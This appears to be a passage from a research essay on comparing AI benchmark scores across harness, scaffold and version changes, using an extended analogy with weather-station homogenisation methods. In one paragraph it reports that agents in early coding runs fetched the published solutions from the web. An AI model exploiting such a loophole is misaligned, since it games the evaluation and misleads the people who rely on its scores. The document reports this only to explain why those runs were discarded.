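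The same fault can be repaired in different ways. The Chinese developer Z.ai had already published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Where a task's instructions and verifier disagreed, Z.ai changed the instructions to match the verifier, while the team behind version 2.1 more often changed the verifier to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues argue that Z.ai's approach gives the agent part of the answer. Both approaches remove the fault, but the repaired tasks can differ in difficulty, so scores on the two versions may not be comparable.

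### Stable ranks with unequal offsets

The rank correlation between the two versions of Terminal-Bench is 0.958, where 1 would mean that all 19 agents kept the same order. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that the broad order is stable, but that absolute scores and comparisons between close competitors can depend on the version. A high rank correlation does not mean that every score moved by about the same amount.

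A perfect rank correlation between old and new scores does not mean that every model's score changed by the same amount. METR's seven models are in the same order under both versions, so their rank correlation is 1, yet their horizons changed by between −57% and +55%. Any conversion that gives higher new scores to models with higher old scores keeps the order, however much it stretches or compresses the scale. Two models change places only if the difference between their offsets is larger than the gap between their scores, so widely spaced models can have very unequal offsets without changing rank.

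Rankings can also change more than a correlation slightly below 1 suggests. With 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved 1.6 places, and some moved three.

Zhu and colleagues' rule for presenting two versions as one series requires stable ranks and roughly uniform shifts. In METR's revision, the ranks were stable but the shifts were not roughly uniform. Stable ranks are not enough when a decision depends on a fixed limit. Suppose a developer had promised extra safety tests for every model with a horizon of more than two hours. o3 ranks third of the seven models under both versions, but its horizon rose from 94 minutes to 121, so the change of test alone would have put it over the limit.

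## Experiments on whether a harness change affects all models equally

METR and the maintainers of Terminal-Bench each changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell from their revisions which kinds of change affect models unequally. Other researchers have changed one component while keeping the models and tasks fixed. Most of them wanted to know how much a score can change, but for correcting a record it matters more whether scores change by similar amounts across models.

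Statisticians call the unequal part of the movement an interaction. For two models A and B, it is

interaction = (B's new score − B's old score) − (A's new score − A's old score).

If a new harness adds six points to model A's score and two to model B's, the interaction is −4, and a laboratory that subtracts A's six points from B's score makes B look four points worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues divide the variance in scores across a set of models and harnesses into parts due to the models, the harnesses and the interaction between them. Subtracting a common offset removes only the part due to the harnesses.

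### Noise that looks like an interaction

An agent rarely does exactly the same thing twice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models, using two scaffolds and two temperatures. The score of an unchanged setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where chance should play little part.

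An interaction combines four scores, so if each has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the interaction has a standard error of √4 × 1.5, or 3 points. Even if a new harness moved both models equally, an experiment with one run per combination of model and harness would show an interaction of about six points or more one time in twenty. With seven models, the largest and smallest offsets would differ by nearly six points on average through chance alone.

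Results on small sets of tasks are noisier still. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three coding scaffolds, or harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. They also reran every model with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. The difference in score between two identical runs then has a standard deviation of √(0.13/45), or 5.4 points. With seven models, this noise alone would separate the largest and smallest offsets by about 15 points on average.

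One of Liu and Han's results shows how easily a single run can mislead. They ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 other tasks from the same benchmark, and in the first run its scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference for that run alone. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

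To separate noise from a real interaction, evaluators can run every model several times in each harness and compare the results task by task. The reruns show how much the scores move when nothing has changed. Five runs of each model and harness combination would cut the standard error of the interaction from 3 points to 1.3. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends calculating in advance how many runs are needed. More tasks also help. Liu and Han estimate that one pair of runs on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. On 45 tasks, even a 13-point difference would be detected only about half the time.

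### More memory, fewer crashes and new solutions

In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for computing resources. Scores were 6 points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest (p < 0.01).

Part of the gain came from fewer crashes. Infrastructure failures ended 5.8% of attempts under the strictest setting, 2.1% with three times the specified resources, and 0.5% with no cap. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the work, explains that resources up to three times the specification mainly prevented spurious failures, while more generous settings let agents solve tasks they previously could not. Preventing spurious failures repairs a fault in the measurement, but the more generous settings make the test itself easier, because agents no longer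 have to use resources economically.

How much a model gains from extra memory depends on how it approaches the task. Some models begin a data-analysis task by installing large software libraries, and a tight memory limit can stop them before they write any of the solution. Others write the code for the mathematics themselves and need little memory. Anthropic found that more resources helped all the Claude models it tried, but by different amounts. The gain also depends on the tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, which need less memory, providing five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

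Time limits can affect models just as unequally. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to choose the generous limits of version 4.0, but Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. Sonnet 5's leaderboard run used more than three times as many tokens as Opus 5's. With tighter limits, Sonnet 5 would probably lose more points than Opus 5.

### Scaffold changes that move scores a lot

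Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking and up to 11 points for GPT-5. These figures are the widest gaps for each model, so they cannot serve as the offset for a particular switch. The two models may also do best in different scaffolds.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, run with a common harness. On a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, it compares SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for such tasks, with a generalist scaffold. Zhang and colleagues list some of the leaderboard's largest gaps. Switching from SWE-Agent to the generalist scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34%, GPT-5's from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's by nearly 48 points.

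These falls are too large to be chance, but they are only weak evidence that the scaffold change affected some models more than others. With 50 tasks and one run of each, a fall of 34 points has a standard error of about nine points, so chance could explain why o4-mini fell 14 points further than the others. The specialist scaffold also did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons on this benchmark, which suggests that much of the effect is shared across models.

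On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well models use websites, Kapoor and colleagues found by contrast that Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Applying the same offset to every model's score would therefore move one developer's scores in the wrong direction.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested for an interaction with hypotheses fixed in advance. Five models attempted 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, three times each in three scaffolds. The simplest was ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, switching from ReAct to this three-role scaffold changed the scores as follows, once Starace had removed attempts affected by a software fault:

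| Model | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +22.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +19.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.6 |

The interaction was statistically significant regardless of how Starace handled the failed attempts, but its size is uncertain. The fault affected only the Claude models. If the failed attempts count as wrong answers, Opus gains 14.0 points instead of 27.9, and its advantage over GPT-5.5 shrinks from 26 points to 12. The ReAct agent also had a web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool, so switching scaffolds changed the tools as well as the division of work.

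### Scaffold changes that move scores little

Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three open-source scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, using two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. With the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between any two scaffolds, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each combination ran only once, so even the 8-point difference may be partly noise.

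Liu and Han's reruns make their comparison more informative. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered 13% of outcomes, the same as a rerun, while changing the model altered 26%. They also ran four models on the larger set of tasks. The differences there, in points with 90% intervals, were:

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) | +4.7 (+1.6 to +7.8) |
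| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | +9.2 (+6.1 to +12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | −0.3 (−1.7 to +1.2) |

The score difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent averaged 0.2 points and did not vary significantly across models (p = 0.06). The difference between mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode averaged about 3 points and clearly varied across models (p < 0.001). An evaluator who used that average to convert OpenCode scores would be wrong by about 6 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 5 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's uncorrected scores differ by less than 2 points, so the conversion would increase its error.

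Liu and Han traced much of Qwen3.8-27B's loss to a limit on the length of a single response. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. The limit ended 34 OpenCode attempts, 33 of which failed. With a higher limit, passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits the explanation but is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076).

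Developers' own scaffolds do not give their models a uniform advantage either. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares them with Inspect on 570 cases, each attempted three times. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its own scaffold and GLM 6.8 points lower, while Claude, GPT and Qwen showed no clear difference. *Harness or Model?* (2026) also reports no clear difference between native and neutral scaffolds for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 private tasks.

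Ordinary updates to a scaffold may matter less than switching to another. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on 50 tasks. They found no significant improvement in the share of tasks solved, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. They could have missed a change of several percentage points with so few tasks, and they could not test whether the updates affect models differently because they used only one.

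### Why the studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, six such models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when run in Claude Code. Liu and Han cite the opposite pattern from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, where one model's scores in five scaffolds spanned 4.9 points and twelve models' scores in one scaffold spanned 16.8. The two results are compatible because similar models have similar scores, which makes any scaffold effect look large by comparison.

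The scaffolds also differ in quality. Liu and Han compared three finished products that can all do the job, whereas the leaderboard's generalist scaffold lacked the specialised tools of its rival. Poor integration can have an even larger effect. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Such a gap mostly reflects unfinished engineering, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a laboratory replaces one working scaffold with another.

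Evidence on whether stronger models are less sensitive to scaffold changes is mixed. Epoch AI says that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Starace predicted the same pattern and found it on GAIA's easier questions, but not on the harder ones, where Opus gained most. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, shows that the result can depend on how success is measured. On one measure, models with higher average scores varied much less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.73). When only full marks counted, the correlation was +0.16. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an offset measured on weak models will shrink predictably for strong ones.

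An offset may not carry over to other tasks either. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, but only 1.8 points higher on the rest of the same benchmark. In *Harness or Model?*, Opus 4.8 did better in one scaffold on repository tasks and in the other on contest tasks, though the split was exploratory. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 combinations of model and scaffold, and the best scaffold for a model depended on the set of tasks. Each task ran only once, so some of those changes may be noise.

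### Questions whose answers depend on the settings

Multiple-choice tests need no scaffold, but their settings can interact with the model just as strongly. Parupudi tested 12 models under 26 settings, all at temperature 0. On average, 85% of a model's correct answers under the standard setting became wrong under at least one other setting. No model answered more than 21.5% of the questions correctly under all 26.

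Parupudi found that, on average, 95.7% of the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking came from questions on which either model's result changed with the settings. On the remaining questions, five of the 11 neighbouring pairs had identical results and four differed on a single question. A typical change of settings reversed the order of 29% of all pairs of models. Mixtral 8x7B ranked 11th under the standard setting and first under another, though by only three questions.

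Getting the same result under all 26 settings is a demanding standard. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering a question correctly under each setting, it would have only about a 6% chance of answering correctly under all 26. Questions that pass are likely to be very easy or very hard for both models, so neighbours would probably tie on them even if one model were better.

The effect of option labels is stronger evidence. Gemma 4 31B came first in all 12 plain settings with lettered options, and Qwen3 14B came first in all six with numbered options. Changing only the labels reversed the winner in all six option orders Parupudi tried. Gemma led Qwen by 8 points (88.0% to 79.9%) in the standard lettered setting, so switching to numbers must have changed the gap between them by more than that. Applying the same correction to every model's score cannot undo such a change.

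Changing the scoring method had the largest effect. When Parupudi varied only the order of the options, models on average answered 60% of the questions correctly every time. This fell to 40% when only the prompt format varied, and to 31% when the scoring switched between reading a written answer and comparing the probabilities of the options. Parupudi tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The effects may be smaller for newer reasoning models, since Epoch AI finds that prompts typically matter little to them on simple benchmarks.

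### Which changes can share an offset

A common offset is easiest to defend when the change has little to do with how a model behaves. If a server fails at random and ends 5% of all attempts, every model loses about 5% of its successes, and dividing each score by 0.95 corrects them all. The evaluator should first check the logs to confirm that failure rates are similar across models. If memory limits cause the failures, models that install large libraries will fail more often.

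It can also be reasonable to use one offset for a switch between two mature scaffolds with similar abilities, provided that no model often runs into their limits. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent come close to this case, and the best common offset for them is about zero. The evaluator still needs to allow for differences between models. Across Liu and Han's four models, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.6 points, but the individual differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, part of which is noise. The uncertainty in a fifth model's converted score is therefore likely to be larger than 0.6 points.

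New tools, tighter limits and a different answer format each need a separate offset for every model, because models differ in how much they rely on what has changed. An average can hide these differences. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks with three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds lowered the combined score by only 0.8 points. The third split each question into parts for separate calls to the model, usually without passing on the answer options. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A single offset for both models would be wrong by at least 17.8 points for one of them.

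Closing a loophole also affects models differently, so a single offset cannot correct all their scores. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had access to the web, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts they fetched the published solution. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built a stricter harness that removes a project's history and blocks most of the internet. In its tests, the stricter harness lowered two models' scores by about 14 and 21 points. The size of the drop depends on how often the model used the loophole and how many of those tasks it could have solved without it, and evaluators can measure the drop only by running the model again.

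## Comparing a weather station with its neighbours

For most breaks in a station's record, nobody ran the old and new instruments side by side, so climatologists estimate the offset by subtracting the records of nearby stations, which have much the same weather, from the station's own. They call this relative homogenisation.

### A new sensor at one of three stations

The invented figures below are monthly temperatures at three neighbouring stations, Hill, Lake and Mill, in °C above or below what is usual for the month. From month 7 on, Mill has a new sensor that reads 0.5 °C too low.

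| Month | Hill | Lake | Mill | Mill − Hill | Mill − Lake | Hill − Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
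| 8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average, 1–6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average, 7–12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

Mill's record shows no sign of the new sensor. It averages 0.0 °C in both halves of the year, because the weather became 0.5 °C warmer just as the sensor began to read 0.5 °C too low. Taken alone, the records from Hill and Lake look more suspicious. But the differences Mill − Hill and Mill − Lake both fall by 0.5 °C in month 7, while Hill − Lake stays around zero. Mill is the only station in both pairs that fell, so the break is probably in its record. A climatologist would lower Mill's first six values by 0.5 °C to match the current sensor, and the corrected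 record would then warm as much as its neighbours' records.

Many methods instead compare each station with a weighted average of its neighbours. *Relative Homogenization of Climatic Time Series* (2024), a review of the field, notes that this usually gives a clearer signal than single pairs. But the neighbours have breaks too. If one of five equally weighted neighbours drops by 0.5 °C, the average drops by 0.1 °C, and the station under test appears to warm by 0.1 °C. With separate pairs, a climatologist can trace the drop to the neighbour that caused it.

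Comparing stations in pairs takes more work, however. *Homogenization of climatic series via pairwise comparisons* (Hannart, Mestre and Naveau, 2009) lists three reasons. There are more series to search, each break could come from either station in a pair, and the pairs give several dates and sizes for the same break, which someone has to reconcile. Earlier climatologists did much of this by hand, but Menne and Williams automated all of it in their pairwise homogenisation algorithm, which NOAA uses for its U.S. and global station records.

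### Choosing the neighbours

For each station, the program takes the 100 nearest others and ranks them by how closely their month-to-month temperature changes correlate with the station's. It uses changes rather than the temperatures themselves because a break alters every later temperature but only one of the changes. It keeps the 40 best-correlated neighbours, then replaces some of them with others from the list if fewer than seven have data for a given period.

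Early records rarely have so many neighbours. In the collection that Lundstad and colleagues corrected, the 1788 to 1853 record from Dawes Point in Australia has no other station close to it in time or space. Ulaanbaatar's record from 1869 to 2015 has no usable neighbour either. Bart, one of the three programs they ran, left out 239 records because it found no neighbour within range. Menne and Williams' program left out only two, but it cannot necessarily correct every record it accepts. If a station has only one neighbour, a break in the difference between their records could come from either station.

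### Testing for a shift

The program then searches each difference series with the standard normal homogeneity test, which Alexandersson published in 1986. The test first rescales the series to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. It then splits the series of *n* months after month *y*, takes the averages *z*₁ and *z*₂ of the two parts, and calculates

*T*(y) = *y* × *z*₁² + (*n* − *y*) × *z*₂².

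It repeats this for every possible *y*, and the largest result is the test statistic, *T*₀. Without a shift, both averages usually stay near zero wherever the split falls. A shift pushes one average above zero and the other below, most strongly when the split is at the shift.

Mill − Hill has an average of −0.25 °C and a standard deviation of 0.284 °C. Splitting it after month 6 gives rescaled averages of +0.88 and −0.88, so *T* is 6 × 0.88² + 6 × 0.88², which is 9.3. No other split gives a higher value, so *T*₀ is also 9.3. *T*₀ is 9.5 for Mill − Lake and 1.2 for Hill − Lake. In random series of 12 values, *T*₀ exceeds about 6 only one time in twenty, so the test indicates a break in both pairs that include Mill but not in Hill − Lake.

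A long series can have many breaks, but the test detects only one at a time. The program therefore splits the series at the strongest break and tests each part again, until it finds no more breaks. As it goes, it checks whether earlier splits are still needed and rejoins the parts if they are not.

The test often misses small breaks. If a series has a shift of size *d* halfway through and a scatter of *s*, *T* is roughly *nd*²/(4*s*² + *d*²). Suppose the monthly differences between two stations scatter by 0.5 °C. A shift of 0.2 °C in the middle of a 20-year series then gives a *T* of about 9, slightly below the threshold of about 10 for a series that long. More neighbours give the program more chances to find the break, but the chances are not independent, because every pair includes the same station's noise.

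The test can miss two opposite breaks that are close together, because the stretch between them is too short to change the averages much. In one of Menne and Williams' simulated records, the program missed a fall of 0.45 standard deviations and a rise of 0.70 ten months later. The test can also find false breaks near the start and end of a record, as Lundstad and colleagues point out. There, one of the two averages comes from only a few months.

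### A sudden shift or a slow drift

The test assumes that the difference between two stations stays level between breaks. If one station slowly warms relative to the other, the test may report a shift somewhere in the middle of the drift. To catch such mistakes, the program fits five descriptions to the stretch around each suspected break: a level line, a slope, a step, a step with the same slope on both sides, and a step with different slopes. More flexible descriptions fit the data better even when the extra flexibility only follows the noise, so the program penalises them through the Bayesian information criterion,

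BIC = *n* ln(SSE/*n*) + *p* ln(*n*),

where SSE is the sum of the squared errors and *p* is the number of parameters, from one for a level line to five for the last description. The lowest value wins. For Mill − Hill, the five values are −28.7, −37.9, −46.0, −43.5 and −42.3, so the program would classify the break as a plain step.

If the program chooses a slope over a step, it discards the break. Gradual warming from a city growing around a station can therefore remain in the record, provided no sudden change interrupts the drift. The distinction between slopes and steps is also unreliable. Menne and Williams found drifts of two years or less almost impossible to tell from steps, and *Relative Homogenization of Climatic Time Series* adds that a gradual change often looks like two successive breaks.

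Stations with both drifts and steps were harder to correct. Minimum temperatures at Cheesman, Colorado, repeatedly drift upward relative to the neighbouring stations, sometimes by more than 4 °C in five years, and then drop back suddenly. Menne and Williams first removed the sudden drops but kept the drifts, which gave the station an impossible warming trend. They judged that 15% to 20% of the corrected U.S. series had unrealistic trends for this reason.

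They solved the problem by treating every break as a plain step when calculating its size. Suppose a thermometer drifts upwards by 1 °C over ten years, drops back by 1 °C, and drifts up again over the next ten. Removing the drop would lower the first ten years by 1 °C and leave a continuous rise of 2 °C. Treating the drop as a plain step means comparing the average of the first ten years with that of the next ten. Both are 0.5 °C too high, so the program makes no correction. The sawtooth pattern remains in the record, but the long-term trend is about right.

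Correcting a station's record with a plain step makes its trend more like its region's trend, which suits studies of climate change. It is less suitable for studies of local effects such as urban growth, because it can remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

It is hard to say how common such drifts are, because small steps that the program misses can look like slopes. About half of the breaks in the U.S. network looked like plain steps and the other half like steps with slopes. But in simulated data without drifts, the program also classified about a fifth of the difference series as having both steps and slopes. When Menne and Williams supplied the true dates of all the steps, that share fell to 3%.

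### Finding the station responsible

To trace a break to a station, the program adds one to the count of both stations in each difference series that has a break on that date. In the example, Mill − Hill and Mill − Lake both have a break, so Mill has a count of two and Hill and Lake have one each. The program attributes the break to the station with the highest count, then subtracts the breaks this explains from the neighbours' counts, which leaves Hill and Lake with zero. It repeats this until no station has a count above one for any date.

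With real data, the pairs rarely give the same month for a break, especially a small one. The program therefore groups dates that are close enough to refer to the same break, allowing a wider range for smaller breaks. If the station history lists a change within that range, the program uses the documented date. Otherwise it uses the date that most pairs gave. At Chula Vista, California, the program found two breaks in the maximum temperatures, which matched documented station moves in January 1982 and April 1985.

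The program also adds changes documented in the station history to its list of breaks, even if the test missed them, and estimates their size along with the rest. It accepts detected breaks that have no documentation too, and *Relative Homogenization of Climatic Time Series* explains why requiring documentation would be a mistake. Suppose a station reads 0.5 °C too high for ten years and then returns to normal, and its history records only the return. Correcting that break alone lowers all earlier readings by 0.5 °C. The ten bad years are then right, but the years before them are 0.5 °C too low, which adds a false warming trend to the record.

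Such documents are scarce outside the United States. In *An Improved Ensemble of Land Surface Air Temperatures Since 1880*, Chan, Gebbie and Huybers (2024) looked for histories of the 27,868 stations in NOAA's global collection. They found documentation of a possible break at only about 10,000 stations, more than 99% of them in the United States or its affiliated islands. More than 90% of the breaks their programs detected worldwide match no documented move or change of instrument.

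### Estimating the adjustment

Once the program has a list of breaks, it estimates the size of each using at least three neighbours that have no break of their own in the 24 months before or after it. If the station has two breaks within 24 months of each other, the program estimates their combined effect.

The correction is the median of these estimates, so one bad neighbour has little influence on it. Before applying it, the program checks whether the estimates agree well enough to rule out zero. For a drop, it adds 2.5 times the distance between the median and the upper quartile to the median, and corrects the record only if the result is still negative. With a median of −0.5 °C and an upper quartile of −0.4 °C, the result is −0.25 °C, so the program corrects the record. If the upper quartile were −0.25 °C, the result would be +0.125 °C, and the program would not correct the record.

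Mill's record would also stay uncorrected, because the station has only two neighbours and six months of data on each side of the break. Chan and colleagues found that, in simulated U.S. networks, the program corrected only 55% of the breaks it identified, because the other breaks were at stations with too few neighbours whose records were unbroken. Leaving out uncertain corrections protects individual records from bad adjustments, but the uncorrected breaks bias the network's average if they mostly shift readings in one direction, as they did after the change to electronic sensors.

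### When most of the stations change together

The figures for Hill, Lake and Mill also fit a different history. Suppose that the weather did not warm, Mill kept its old sensor, and Hill and Lake both received new ones that read 0.5 °C too high. Every number in the table would be the same. The program would again attribute the discrepancy to Mill, and after its correction all three stations would show 0.5 °C of warming that never happened.

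This happens because the counting works like a majority vote. Suppose *k* of *N* stations shift by the same amount in the same month, and the program compares every station with every other. Each station that changed has a break in *N* − *k* of its pairs, and each station that did not change has a break in *k* of its pairs. The program therefore attributes the breaks to the right stations if fewer than half changed, and to the wrong ones if more than half did. If all of them changed, the shift cancels in every pair, so the program cannot detect it.

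Comparing stations therefore misses even a large change if the whole network makes it at once, as Menne and Williams acknowledge. They expected their program to cope with the new U.S. thermometers because the weather service installed them over several years, so only some of a station's neighbours changed at about the same time. The Stevenson screen is harder to correct for because whole regions adopted it within a short period, so climatologists need side-by-side readings like those of Wallis and colleagues to measure its effect.

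Gradual changes can cancel in the same way. If all the stations in an area are in growing towns that warm at the same rate, the differences between them stay constant and the program detects no drift.

One remedy is to use neighbours further away, in a region or country that made the change at another time. Distant stations share less of the weather, so the differences between them are noisier. Another remedy is to use a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a forecasting model with observations, as an artificial neighbour. Rohde, Calvert and Hausfather (2026), in *Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature*, point out that two leading reanalyses do not directly take in most station temperatures, which makes them partly independent of the thermometers. But a reanalysis can drift when its own sources change, as they did when satellite data became available in the late 1970s.

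### Revising the algorithm

Chan and colleagues changed the algorithm because its test for shifts treats each month's difference between two stations as independent of the previous month's. But a station that is unusually warm compared with its neighbour in one month is often still warm in the next, and a run of such months can look like a break. For a series of more than 500 months with a correlation of 0.3 between successive months, the threshold for *T*₀ has to be more than 1.7 times as high to keep false breaks as rare as they would be without the correlation.

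They wrote two new versions. The first keeps the old test but sets the threshold according to the correlation in each series. The second chooses all the break dates in a difference series together, with a penalty for each additional break, and takes about 10 seconds instead of 0.1 for a 50-year series. Both make several rounds of corrections, so if a break has too few intact neighbours in the first round, the next round can correct it using neighbours that have already been corrected. On the global collection, the repeated rounds raised the number of corrections in the first version from about 54,000 to 69,000.

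The final record averages 100 runs with different settings, half from each version. The corrections raise the warming trend over land since 1880 by 0.16 °C per century (95% interval 0.12–0.19) compared with the raw data, mainly by lowering temperatures before the 1940s. In the corrected record, land warmed by 1.65 °C (1.62–1.69) between 1880–1900 and 2010–22, and the corrections account for about 0.2 °C of that. Warming between the same periods is 1.70 °C in NOAA's record, 1.66 °C in the record from the research group Berkeley Earth, and 1.50 °C (1.27–1.72) in CRUTEM5, a British record that relies on corrections by national and regional projects.

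The new methods themselves may have changed the global trend very little. When Chan and colleagues ran their own copy of the original algorithm, it added 0.16 °C per century, and each new version added 0.17 °C at its standard settings. NOAA's published corrections add 0.19 °C, so most of the gap between their record and NOAA's probably has another cause. They suggest it may be the station histories, which NOAA uses and they do not.

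The choice of method matters more for regions than for the global average. The two new versions' annual corrections typically differ by 0.02 °C for the global land average, but by 0.26 °C for a single 5° by 5° grid box. The narrow interval around 1.65 °C covers only the uncertainty from the algorithms and their settings. CRUTEM5's wider interval includes sampling errors and the effects of old shelters, and all three of the other estimates fall within it.

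### Solving for all breaks together, or cutting the record

Some methods estimate all the breaks together instead of correcting them one at a time. PRODIGE, developed by Caussinus and Mestre, and its successors HOMER and ACMANT treat each observed value as the sum of a regional climate shared by all stations, a constant for each unbroken stretch of a station's record, and noise. They first fit a series of steps to each record to find the breaks, then solve linear equations for the constants of all stations at once. *Relative Homogenization of Climatic Time Series* argues that this avoids a common problem with repeated corrections, in which an error in one record spreads to its neighbours, so that the records agree with one another but not with the true climate. Joint estimation still depends on finding the right breaks, and it cannot separate a shift at every station from a shift in the regional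 climate.

Hannart, Mestre and Naveau (2014), in *An automatized homogenization procedure via pairwise comparisons*, also compare stations in pairs, but instead of counting breaks, they group breaks from different pairs by how likely they are to be the same event. They report that their method did better than Menne and Williams' program on simulated data. Their corrections made the warming trends in Argentina stronger and more uniform across the country.

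Instead of adjusting station records before averaging them, Berkeley Earth cuts each record at its breaks and treats the pieces as separate stations, a method it calls the "scalpel". When it calculates the regional average, it estimates a baseline for each piece by comparing it with the other stations over the same period. If Mill's record were cut after month 6, both pieces would average 0.0 °C, while Hill and Lake average 0.0 °C in the first half of the year and 0.5 °C in the second. The second piece would therefore get a baseline 0.5 °C lower than the first, which has the same effect as the correction.

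Rohde and colleagues keep this method in the latest version of the Berkeley Earth record, which uses 58,311 stations. Berkeley Earth's estimate of 1.66 °C is close to Chan and colleagues' 1.65 °C, which shows that cutting and adjusting give nearly the same result. This agreement is weaker evidence that the result is right, because Berkeley Earth finds breaks in much the same way as Menne and Williams' program and so has the same blind spot. Cutting also needs overlapping records. If a country changed all its instruments in one month and Berkeley Earth cut every record there, no piece would span the change, and only stations across the border could connect the temperatures before and after it.

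## Linking evaluations through shared models and shared tasks

A nearby station makes a good reference because it has almost the same weather but usually a different history of instruments. An evaluator who cannot run an old model on a new test needs a similar reference, which could be another benchmark run on the same models, another model tested on the same benchmark, or a set of tasks left unchanged when the rest of the test was revised.

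### What could stand in for a neighbour

Other benchmarks are the closest equivalent to neighbouring stations. If a laboratory changes the harness of its coding test, its models' scores on a mathematics exam don't change. Models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, much as neighbouring stations share the same weather. But stations 20 km apart have similar temperatures for physical reasons that will still hold in ten years, while benchmark scores rise together because developers have so far improved many skills at once. A developer who trains mainly on code can raise the coding score without raising the mathematics score, and a comparison of the two benchmarks could then mistake real progress for a break.

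Other models on the same benchmark share its harness and therefore its breaks, so they are no help in finding one. The same problem arises in a station network when every station gets a new thermometer in the same month. However, these models are very good for measuring a break that evaluators already know about, because a model with frozen weights has exactly the same ability before and after the change, while the weather at a neighbouring station varies.

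Unchanged tasks can be used to compare old and new models when no model took both versions, for example because a developer withdrew the older models before the revision. The comparison works if those tasks are as hard in the new version as in the old one.

### How anchor items link two tests

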